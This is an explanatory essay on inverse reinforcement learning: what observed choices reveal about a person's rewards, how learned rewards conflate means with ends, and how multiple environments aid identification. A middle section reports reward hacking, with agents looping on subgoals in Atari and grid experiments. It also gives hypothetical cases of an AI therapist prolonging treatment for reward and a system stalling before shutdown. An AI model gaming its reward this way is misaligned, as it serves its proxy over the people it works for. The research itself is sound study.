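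In one of Lucas's examples, people base their spending on their long-run income, which they estimate from what they have earned so far. An economist who relates spending to present and past income will predict it well. Then the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income. People know they are richer, so they raise their spending in full at once. The economist's equation treats the first payments as partly temporary and predicts a smaller rise that builds up over time. The forecast eventually catches up with actual spending, but Lucas shows that it may never do so if the supplement keeps growing.

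How long people expect a change to last can greatly affect how they respond to it. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is usually absent for about five years and then available for about one. He calculated that when the credit became available, the stock of capital firms want would rise by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. That method treated every credit as permanent, but firms would hurry to use this one before it ended. The worker's doubts about whether the free food will last matter for the same reason.

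Lucas's remedy was to model how people's decision rules depend on their circumstances. This requires some knowledge of what people are trying to achieve, which in his spending example comes from economic theory. Cao and colleagues cite his critique as a reason for wanting a person's actual rewards rather than any rewards that fit their choices. Their theorem shows that choices made under the old circumstances cannot identify those actual rewards.

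An observer may still be able to make some predictions without knowing the rewards. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, set out when every set of rewards that fits the old choices gives the same prediction for a particular change. Their models are close to the softmax model above, with rewards called "payoffs", and also leave one reward undetermined for each state. The table applies some of their results to the worker, with the rewards for resting and for an evening without food set to zero.

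| Change | Attendance under A | Attendance under B | Do old choices settle the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a bonus worth 1 for each shift | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| All her rewards halve | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| Only the reward of work itself halves | 92% | 73% | Not in general |
| Food arrives whether or not she works | 27% | 88% | Not in general |

The observer can predict the effect of the bonus because they already know that working beats resting by 2 in total, and adding 1 makes it 3 whatever the 2 consists of. The observer cannot predict the effect of halving the reward of work itself, because she would work more under A, where the job becomes less unpleasant, and less under B, where it becomes less pleasant.

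We cannot also treat free food as a bonus by adding its worth to the reward for resting, because Kalouptsidi and colleagues require that the observer can specify the amount in advance. Here the observer does not know the amount, which is 3 under A and 0 under B.

Old choices predict how people will respond to some changes in the available actions but not others. If an action disappears and everything else stays the same, the old choices are enough to predict how people will divide their time among the remaining actions. If the warehouse ended a night shift, for example, an observer could predict how the worker would choose between the day shift and rest. A new action is predictable only if its payoffs and consequences are suitable combinations of those of existing actions. Her attendance would therefore do little to predict whether she would take on a football club's accounts.

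Prediction generally fails when a change affects what actions lead to, as free food does. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find an exception for conditions that people respond to but do not control. Suppose food prices had risen and fallen for years and the observer knew the form in which prices entered the worker's payoffs. The observer could then predict how she would respond if prices became more volatile. But whether her cupboard is full has always depended on her own choices, so the exception does not cover free food.

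Predicting what people will do is also easier than predicting how well off they will be. If all the worker's rewards halved, an observer could predict her attendance but not whether she would be better or worse off. She would be worse off if her life was good on the whole and better off if it was bad. Her behaviour doesn't reveal which, because adding the same amount to every reward can make a bad life good without changing what she does.

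Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how large the errors can be in a simulated market. In the true model, a firm pays 9 to enter the market and 5.5 per period to stay in it, and it receives 10 for its equipment when it leaves. Researchers seldom have data on these amounts, so they usually set one to zero. If they set the equipment payment to zero, the firm's choices imply that it receives 0.5 for entering. If they set the running cost to zero, the same choices imply an entry cost of 113.5 and a payment on leaving of 120. Both versions reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly.

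All three models also predict that a flat entry subsidy of 0.9 would raise the chance that a firm enters when demand is low from 73% to 80%. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost should have the same effect, since the true entry cost is 9. But the version with no payment for equipment predicts a slight fall in entry, because its entry cost is negative and the subsidy becomes a tax. The version with no running cost predicts that almost every firm will enter.

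A study of American farmland in the same paper suggests what sort of evidence could supply the missing information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated farmers' payoffs once by the usual method of setting some of them to zero, and once by using the resale price of land. A field's price roughly measures all the future reward a buyer expects from it, so it can stand in for the missing value function. The two estimates agreed on how planting would respond in the long run to higher crop returns. But for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the usual method predicted more cropland and the land-price method predicted less. An observer of the worker's choices has no such price to use, because nobody buys and sells her evenings.

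All these results take the discount factor as known, and choices alone do not reveal that either. If the worker gave no thought to the future, dinner could not explain why she goes to work in the morning, and explanation B would have to be right. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) show that assumptions from economic theory can narrow the discount factor's range. One such assumption is that a higher market return never makes a crop less rewarding to plant. For one group of Iowa farmers, it placed the yearly discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume. With enough restrictions of this kind, researchers can also identify the payoffs without setting any action's payoff to zero.

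We can fairly safely assume that farmers prefer more profit to less. No theory supports an equally safe assumption about whether people like lifting boxes. But even a rough assumption can narrow the predictions for the worker. If an observer is confident that food accounts for between 1 and 3 of her reasons for working, her attendance once the food is free should be between 27% and 73%. Better evidence about what the food is worth to her would narrow that range, but more years of attendance records would not.

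## What happens when a system learns a means as an end

The observer who chose the wrong explanation for the warehouse worker's attendance could still predict it correctly until the free food arrived. An AI system that acts on what it has learned can go wrong sooner, even if the environment never changes, because it looks for policies that nobody there has tried. Marklund and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and her vegetables, call one failure of this kind conflation. The system mixes part of the person's value function into the reward function it learns, so it treats her means as ends.

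### The degree of conflation

Let r be the person's true reward function and V her value function. The system learns a substitute, r̂, which researchers call a proxy. The proxy conflates r and V if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV

for some positive number c, some number k and some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the system has simply learned the value function. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best.

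A policy's score here is its long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. Total future reward would then be infinite, so V instead sums each future reward minus the best achievable average.

### An example with three states

Their main example has three states, which we can picture as an ordinary day (the common state, with a reward of 0), a day of cooking (the instrumental goal, with a reward of −1), and a family feast (the terminal goal, with a large reward M). On an ordinary day the system can try to arrange a feast, but the relatives are free with only a small probability ε. If they are free, the next day is a cooking day. The system can then either serve the feast or spend another day cooking. After the feast, ordinary days return.

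Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. If the system always moves on, a full round takes 102 days on average: 100 ordinary days, one of cooking and one of feasting. Each round earns 99, or about 0.97 a day, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to start cooking and never serve, which averages −1 a day.

Suppose the proxy matches the true reward for everything except cooking, which it rewards with 5. Under the proxy, a full round earns 105 in 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while cooking every day earns 5 a day. A system that maximises the proxy will therefore cook forever, and its true reward will average −1 a day. A feast still earns twenty times as much proxy reward as a day of cooking, but it requires about a hundred ordinary days.

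A very small β is enough to cause this. If we set V to zero on an ordinary day, it is about 97 on a cooking day and 99 at the feast, because someone who has started cooking is already close to the feast. The true rewards of cooking and feasting differ by 101, but their values under V differ by only about 2, so mixing in a little of V greatly raises the reward for cooking. With these numbers, endless cooking becomes the best policy under the proxy once β passes about 0.02. In general, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so there is less room for error when the terminal goal is more rewarding and harder to reach.

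Marklund and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that no fixed degree of conflation is safe in this example. However small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy the worst one for the person. The bounds in their proof are conservative. At M = 100 they cover only β above 0.3, but direct calculation shows that the failure begins at 0.02.

They identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive:

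- Some states offer high reward but cannot be visited often, like the feast.
- Some states have a high value function and can be visited often, but offer a reward well below average, like the cooking.

If the family could feast every day, the system would choose that instead. If each feast allowed only one day of cooking, the mistaken reward could not accumulate.

Conflation can do harm that potential shaping does not, because it rewards the system for a state's usefulness on every step the system spends there and, unlike shaping, does not take back the bonus when the system leaves.

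### How a standard training method produces it

In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues made popular in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The method assumes that people judge only what the clips show, so that the log-odds of choosing one clip equal the difference between the two clips' total rewards. But people often look ahead. A chess player shown two short sequences of moves will probably prefer the one that leaves her in a winning position, even if neither shows a win.

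Suppose that each clip shows a single transition. Both start in state s, but one ends in state x and the other in state y. Someone who looks ahead adds the reward at the start to her value function at the end, so her log-odds of choosing the first clip are

[r(s) + V(x)] − [r(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y)

The learner adds up its estimated rewards for the two states in each clip. The shared start cancels here too, so the learner models the same log-odds as r̂(x) − r̂(y). With unlimited data, it will choose r̂ so that these differences match the true log-odds. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or indirectly, r̂ must equal V plus a constant. This is Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues, and it means β is 1.

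Ordinary tests on new comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. A person who looks ahead would choose serving the feast over another day of cooking about 88% of the time, and the learned proxy predicts exactly that. Yet a system that maximises the proxy will cook forever, because the proxy gives cooking a reward of 97 a day and a full round only about 1.9. Theorem 3 shows that a proxy learned this way leads to the worst policy for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M is above a low threshold, about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of r and V instead of V alone.

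### Three models of what a comparison expresses

The learner went wrong because it had the wrong model of how people compare clips. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) set out three such models in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Each gives a clip a score, and people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher score.

Partial return, which the 2017 method assumes, is the sum of the rewards in the clip. Cumulative advantage, which Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed, adds up how good each action was compared with the best one available, so the best action scores zero and any other scores below zero. Bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the person's value function at the end of the clip.

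Marklund and Van Roy compare the models using a robot that looks for treasure on a grid and loses 1 point for each step. In clip A, the robot moves to the left edge and loses 1 point. In clip B, it gets closer to the treasure and loses 2. Under partial return, A is better because the robot loses fewer points. Most people would choose B, but someone who believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right might choose A, because she thinks it brings the robot nearly to the treasure.

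If that belief is false, a learner that assumes cumulative advantage will misread her choice. Its model of the grid includes the walls, and it assumes that she accounts for them too, so it infers that she wants the robot at the left edge. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to her expectations, because it estimates r and V separately and V doesn't have to be correct. With enough data, it recovers both the reward function, up to a constant, and her mistaken expectations.

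This is possible because clips that end in the same state lead to the same expected future, so V cancels and any preference between them must come from what happened during the clips. The clips also need to start in different states. If both clips in every pair started in the same state, potential shaping could still move reward between r and V without changing anyone's choices.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The two people chose differently between pairs of clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with only 25 states. It learned more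 slowly when the value function was larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

The table shows when each learner recovers a reward function that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data. In the middle row, the learner has a correct model of the environment.

| How the person compares clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
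|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Knox and colleagues found that using advantage as a reward preserves the best policies, even though using the value function as a reward can be very harmful. Advantage preserves them because it equals the true reward plus potential shaping, apart from a constant. But they also found that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated advantage.

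The guarantee for bootstrapped return depends on two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over whole futures. If a worker values packing medicine only while somebody needs it, she satisfies this axiom only if the description of each state includes whether anybody does. The second is that her choices between clips agree with her preferences over whole futures. She must imagine every clip continuing according to the same fixed beliefs about how the world works and how the agent behaves. Under those beliefs, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run, which excludes someone who thinks a single mistake could ruin everything permanently. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are unsure how the world works and who learn from the clips they watch.

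### Evidence from games and later work

In an early case from 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, as Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top. It could stay there indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

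A more recent experiment produced similar behaviour for a different reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a small grid in which a robot earns reward the first time it visits each tomato plant. The learner saw many pairs of runs in which the better run had more visits to tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons it had learned to reward every visit, and the robot stayed at a single plant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this as a case of confusing instrumental and terminal goals. But they generated the comparisons from the true rewards of whole runs, not from anyone's predictions of future reward, so the experiment does not test Theorem 2. It shows that a learner can mistake a means for an end even when the comparisons it learns from do not contain that mistake.

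Their remedy starts with a hand-written reward function and uses comparisons to correct it, mainly by lowering rewards that are too high. It avoided the looping in this test but failed when they started from a random reward function, so it depends on someone starting with a roughly correct idea of the goal.

The same problem arises when people or programs judge a language model's unfinished reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that people judge a partial solution by where they expect it to lead. Some automatic systems score a step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. That score estimates the value function, but developers often use it as a reward. Kim and colleagues instead treat a preference as a judgement of how far a step falls short of the best one available,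 and report better results on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. Their approach resembles cumulative advantage, so it may also go wrong when the judges have false expectations.

Other researchers deliberately learn the value function. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that uses when a person steps in to correct a robot, and what she does instead, to infer how she rates the robot's situation. This avoids mistaking a means for an end as long as nobody later uses the learned value function as a reward function.

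### How far the result extends

Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a broader theorem to future work. They think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V, though they expect people's anticipation of the future to influence that function heavily.

Their main practical case is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, some of whom wash their hands repeatedly. A human therapist might ask a patient to hold off washing for a minute, and then for longer and longer. Suppose the AI therapist learns its reward function from people's choices between transcripts of such sessions. It will probably learn to reward short periods of holding off, because they are a step towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves and provides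 no more reward, so the system may earn the most reward by asking for one minute again and again.

They also describe a system whose user ultimately wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutting down are useful, so a system that conflates means and ends might get reward for them. It could then keep taking those steps without ever finishing, because it can collect the reward only while it is running.

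Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a company that noticed its therapist doing this would fix the problem, but the system might then pursue another intermediate goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally that designers can usually correct any one failure once they know about it, but cannot list all possible failures in advance.

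It is also unclear how much harm conflation would do. In the three-state example, "severe" means that no policy could do worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a proxy can rank some policies wrongly without leading to a harmful one. Marklund and colleagues (2026) define catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing. In the three-state example, an agent that chose each action by coin toss would average about 0.48, because it would eventually serve the feast. The system that skilfully maximises the wrong reward averages −1. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what the −1 stands for.

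### The opposite mistake

A system can also mistake a terminal value for a means. If Alice enjoys vegetables but her assistant infers that she eats them only for her health, it may give her the pill and stop cooking them.

Reversing the error in the feast example shows how this works. Suppose the person loves cooking, with a true reward of 5, but the system has learned to treat it as a chore with a reward of −1. A caterer then offers to supply the food, so the system can go straight from an ordinary day to a feast. By the system's figures, this raises the average reward from 0.97 to 0.99. But the person now gets 100 from each feast instead of 105 from cooking and feasting, and she would have been happiest cooking every day.

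This mistake is harder to notice. If an assistant keeps cooking and never serves the feast, the family will soon notice. If it hires a caterer instead, the family still gets its feasts, and the number of feasts will rise slightly. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. If nobody measures the pleasure of cooking, the system has no incentive to preserve it.

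Guarding against treating a means as an end can make a system more likely to treat an end as a mere means. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to reward the real goal and not the subgoals that lead to it. This works well in chess, where everyone agrees that the goal is to win and capturing a queen is only a means. In a person's life, the designer first has to know which activities are subgoals. Removing the reward for cooking will keep the system from cooking endlessly, but will also lead it to hire a caterer for someone who loves to cook. Once she stops cooking, the system will have little chance to learn that she misses it unless somebody asks her.

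## Learning from people in several environments

A few weeks of free food might show whether the warehouse worker goes in for the food or for the work, which more attendance records would not. If her attendance falls from 88% of mornings to 27%, a drop in her log-odds of working from 2 to −1, explanation A was right and she went in for the food. If it stays at 88%, explanation B was right and she likes the work itself.

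### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues, who proved that one environment leaves the value function open, also worked out when a second environment settles it. In the first environment, every candidate value function v comes with its own reward function. In the second, which has transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃, the observer sees a policy π̃ and has another unknown value function ṽ. If the person's reward function is the same in both, the two formulas for it must agree for every state s and action a:

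λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s) = λ log π̃(a|s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) ṽ(s') + ṽ(s)

The observer knows everything here except v and ṽ. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k equations for 2n unknown numbers.

Some of these equations may repeat others, so counting them is not enough. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s')

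holds for every state and action only when w or w̃ is a constant function. The left side gives every change to the reward function that would leave behaviour the same in the first environment, and the right side does this for the second. In a value-distinguishing pair, then, the only change that can go unnoticed in both environments is adding the same amount to every reward. Their Theorem 2 states that two policies from such a pair determine the reward function up to that added amount, unless no single reward function fits them both.

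The two environments may differ only in how patient the person is. If the worker came to care half as much about the evening ahead, the food would add 1.5 to her log-odds of attending instead of 3. Her attendance would fall to 62% under A and stay at 88% under B.

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test that a computer can run. The test puts the coefficients of v and ṽ into a matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In the paper's experiment, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed.

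The worker's two environments fail the test. She has three states, so the observer needs five independent equations, but her two options in the morning and one in each evening provide only four. Her behaviour doesn't show whether she likes mornings better than evenings, because every day so far has had one of each. This gap doesn't affect the observer's prediction of what she would do if food came on half of the days she rested. Under A, her log-odds of working would be −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so she would work on 62% of mornings. The gap would matter if resting let her sleep straight through to the next morning.

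Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this. Observing a person in two environments is enough to predict their behaviour in a third exactly when observing them in the third would reveal nothing more about their reward function. They tested this on a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity rises and falls by itself. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the rewards, but the two observed environments were enough to predict the firm's investment in a third, where the shocks to productivity were at least fifteen times as large.

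Rolland and colleagues also show that an observer cannot learn some facts, however many environments they see, if the state includes an exogenous variable, which is one that neither people's actions nor anything else in the model affects. Suppose the worker's days are wet or dry. The observer can learn that she works less in the rain, but not whether she likes rainy days, because she can't affect the weather. An economy in which food is free is similar, since one person has almost no effect on whether it exists. Her choices could show how she behaves in that economy, but not whether she is glad to live in it.

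### Environments that differ too little

These results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that with limited data, two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless. Their example has two states, only one of which carries a reward. The agent's actions have no effect on which state it reaches in one environment and only a slight effect in the other. Its choices therefore fit the exact opposite of its true reward function almost as well as the true one. A system that learned the opposite would do very badly in a third environment where actions determined the state.

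The table shows the same problem for the worker if free food comes on only some of the days she rests. The last column gives the number of mornings before the gap between the two predictions is twice the typical sampling error.

| Free food arrives on | Attendance under A | Attendance under B | Mornings needed to tell A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rest days | 88.1% | 88.1% | No number is enough |
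| One rest day in a hundred | 87.8% | 88.1% | About 42,000 |
| Half of rest days | 62% | 88% | About 14 |
| Every rest day | 27% | 88% | A few |

Forty-two thousand mornings is about 115 years.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an angle to measure how much two environments differ. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same form a flat space, like a line or a plane, and its tilt varies between environments. All these spaces share the direction that adds a constant to every reward, so the first principal angle between any two of them is zero. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between them after setting that direction aside. If θ₂ is small, the spaces are almost parallel, and a badly wrong reward function can lie close to both.

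Suppose the learned reward function explains both policies to within an error ε̂. Their Theorem 3.10 then limits the loss in any new environment to

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this limit. The constants can make the limit very loose, but a test on a simulated grid agreed with its direction. One agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learned rewards worked better under a south wind when the two original winds had been stronger.

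Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward function learned in one environment works reasonably well in environments close to it. In the second row of the table, for example, an observer would need a lifetime to tell A from B, but could use either to predict the worker's attendance to within half a percentage point.

### Choosing which environments to watch

An observer who can choose the environments needs far fewer of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagined an experimenter who can set any rules for an agent that always takes the best action and whose rewards depend only on its state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, pairing off states and letting the agent stay in one or move to the other. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying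 there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches, which shows where that state lies between the worst and the best. One experiment can test many states at once, so for d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε).

Nobody can rearrange a person's life like this, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments. The experimenter picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They tested this rule on simulated mazes in which the best square had a reward of 10. The best estimate they could get from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

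The choice of environment matters because one environment can reveal strictly more than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned from unlimited feedback in the second can still fail in the first.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method of choosing environments with a proven limit on how much data it needs. It assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, and works as follows:

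1. Watch the person in each environment on the list in turn, going round the list until there is a reliable estimate of the reward function.
2. For each environment, calculate how much the person's behaviour there would change if the estimate were wrong in each possible direction.
3. Compare this with the data so far, and pick the environment that would reveal most about the directions where the data are thin.
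4. Watch the person there, update the estimate and return to step 2.

They use the learned reward function to choose a policy in each environment on the list, and measure the loss as the largest shortfall from the best policy in any of those environments. After n rounds this loss is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. The length of the list affects only how long step 1 takes. If the observer cycled through the list instead, the guaranteed loss would grow with the number of environments.

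In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze worked as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did with 100. But this result came from a version of the method that skipped step 1, and the proof does not cover that version. The full method caught up with that version only after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing among environments gave no advantage when they all provided the same information.

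The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent that cannot reach a goal moves evenly among the open squares, which shows that it values none of them more than the others. Free food helps reveal the worker's values in a similar way, because she gets dinner whether or not she works. Any preference she still shows between working and resting must have another source.

Learning a reward function in one environment and planning with it in another can also add avoidable errors. The usual way is to estimate the reward function first and then treat it as correct when planning for the new environment, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) compare this with their "coupled minimax" method, which solves the equations for both environments together and so cancels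 most of the effect of a poor fit in the first. On a simulator of sepsis treatment with few expert demonstrations, their method cut the squared error in the new environment's value function from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment decisions improved much less, with their shortfall from the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

This method does not show whether explanation A or B is correct. It needs an "anchor", an assumption that fixes the reward of some standard choice in every state, such as giving no treatment. The worker has no choice to make in the evening, so an anchor would directly fix the worth of her dinner. If the researchers set that worth to zero, they would conclude B regardless of which explanation was true.

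### People whose values change

The methods for combining environments assume the person has the same reward function in all of them. But a change in environment big enough to be informative may also change what the person values. Suppose explanation B was right when the free food began, and the worker went in because she liked the work. After a year of free mornings she has come to love them, and the warehouse now seems noisy and dull. Her log-odds have fallen from 2 to −1. An observer who assumes her tastes are fixed will settle on explanation A and predict that she would return to 88% attendance if the food stopped. She would actually stay at 27%, because food was never her reason for going.

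Bringing back the old rules would expose the mistake, so observing the end of a scheme can be as informative as observing its start. Timing also matters, because in the first weeks her tastes have had little time to change, but she may doubt that the food will last. A year later she trusts that it will, but she may want different things. With enough observed choices, the exception in Theorem 2 also helps, because if no single reward function fits the policies, something other than the rules has changed. The worker's two attendance rates are too little data for this, since some reward function will always fit both.

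*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes. A person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. An action can change both θ and the person's situation. To predict what the worker will do in this model, an observer would need to know her current tastes and how free mornings alter them.

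An AI system that serves her would also need a rule for choosing which of her reward functions to serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 but, once converted, rates it at 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. A system that uses only his initial ratings will leave him alone, but it would keep him a believer if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count, and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

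An assistant can avoid this choice when the same action is best under every reward function the person might come to have. If the worker would want the warehouse to hold her place open whether she had her current tastes or those she might have in a year, the assistant can ask for that without deciding which tastes should count.

### People who choose badly

The observer also needs to know how a person's wants turn into choices. Suppose explanation A is true and food now arrives every day, but the worker thinks there is only an even chance of a delivery if she rests. She will work on 62% of mornings, which is a log-odds of 0.5. An observer who assumes she knows the food will arrive will conclude that she mildly likes work, when in fact she dislikes it.

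Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a person's planner as whatever turns her reward function into a policy, including all her biases and mistakes. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Observing the person in more environments does not solve this, because a planner can also account for whatever she does in the new ones.

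We might hope to solve the problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the reward function. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, these absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The worker wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
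- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always fails.

An observer who accepted the second explanation would treat every means as an end, and would conclude that the worker waits for the bus, lifts boxes and eats dinner each for its own sake. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about as simple, in which all the rewards and the planner are reversed. In the mirror image of explanation A, the worker wants to go hungry but consistently chooses actions that prevent it.

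Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation would be more complicated than the absurd ones because it would have to state the exact size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind when someone argues with them.

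They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Even a modest assumption, such as that the worker would rather eat than go hungry, is enough to reject the mirror image of explanation A.

An observer also needs no theory of her motives to predict what she will do under rules it has already seen. For new rules, a roughly correct model of how she chooses may be good enough. Villin and colleagues show that if people depart from the assumed model, the extra error is proportional to how far they fall short of the best policy. That error is small for someone who occasionally misjudges a morning, but it could be large for someone who has misunderstood the whole scheme.

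### Environments nobody has lived in

Even with stable tastes and a good model of choice, the observed environments may not cover the one that matters. Villin and colleagues split the possible loss in an environment outside their list into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as before. The other is a bias that more demonstrations from the same list cannot reduce. Its size depends on how much behaviour in the new environment is affected by parts of the reward function that no environment on the list reveals.

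They tested learned reward functions on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a varied but uneven list of environments, the worst loss was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with rotation and 0.24 with a single environment. When the environments on the list all differed from each other to a similar degree, active choice and rotation both reduced the worst loss to about 0.03. The makeup of the list seems to have mattered more than how the learner chose from it.

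Nobody has lived in a society without economic necessity, so no list of environments includes one. Lottery winners and people who receive cash transfers live among others who still have to work. Suppose the worker's log-odds of 2 consist of −0.5 for the work itself and 2.5 for the company of her colleagues. She will keep working on 88% of mornings if she alone gets free food, but on 38% if everyone gets it and her colleagues leave.

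Environments that each remove one thing may together show what a person would value in a target environment that none of them resembles. A month of solitary night shifts could show how much she values her colleagues' company while she still needs the wage, and free food for her alone could show how much she values the wage. In the model of Villin and colleagues, information from different environments adds up in this way. Adding it up would not be enough if the effects depended on each other. For example, she might enjoy her colleagues' company mostly because they all have to be there, and neither experiment would reveal that.

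Other people's behaviour can fill some of the gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from agents who have different reward functions but live in the same environment. It assumes that all these reward functions are mixtures of a few common ingredients. Each agent then doesn't need to visit every state, as long as others do. The worker may never have had a day with plenty of food and no need to earn money, but her retired neighbour has one every day. The neighbour's behaviour is informative about the worker only if their tastes have the same ingredients, and pooling cannot cover a state that nobody has visited.

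An observer can sometimes tell in advance that its evidence will not be enough. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues uses only the rules of the environments and people's discount factors, so an observer could run it on a target environment before anyone lived there. But somebody would first have to write down the target's rules, which would be hard for a society without economic necessity. Whether a warehouse there still had anyone in it, for example, would depend on what millions of other people chose to do.

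If AI removes needs gradually, people's behaviour will be easier to predict, because each stage will be close to the one before and how people behave in it will be new evidence about the next. Prediction would work less well if a need disappeared all at once, or if a small change led so many people to leave their jobs that those who had meant to stay found themselves alone.

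## How a means becomes an end in one person

A worker who took her job to buy food may, ten years later, want the job for its own sake. An observer who went by her original reason would then wrongly expect her to quit if food became free. Philosophers and psychologists have described this change for more than 150 years. Their explanations differ on what she will do when the original reward stops, and on whether she has acquired a new terminal value or only behaves as if she had.

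### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

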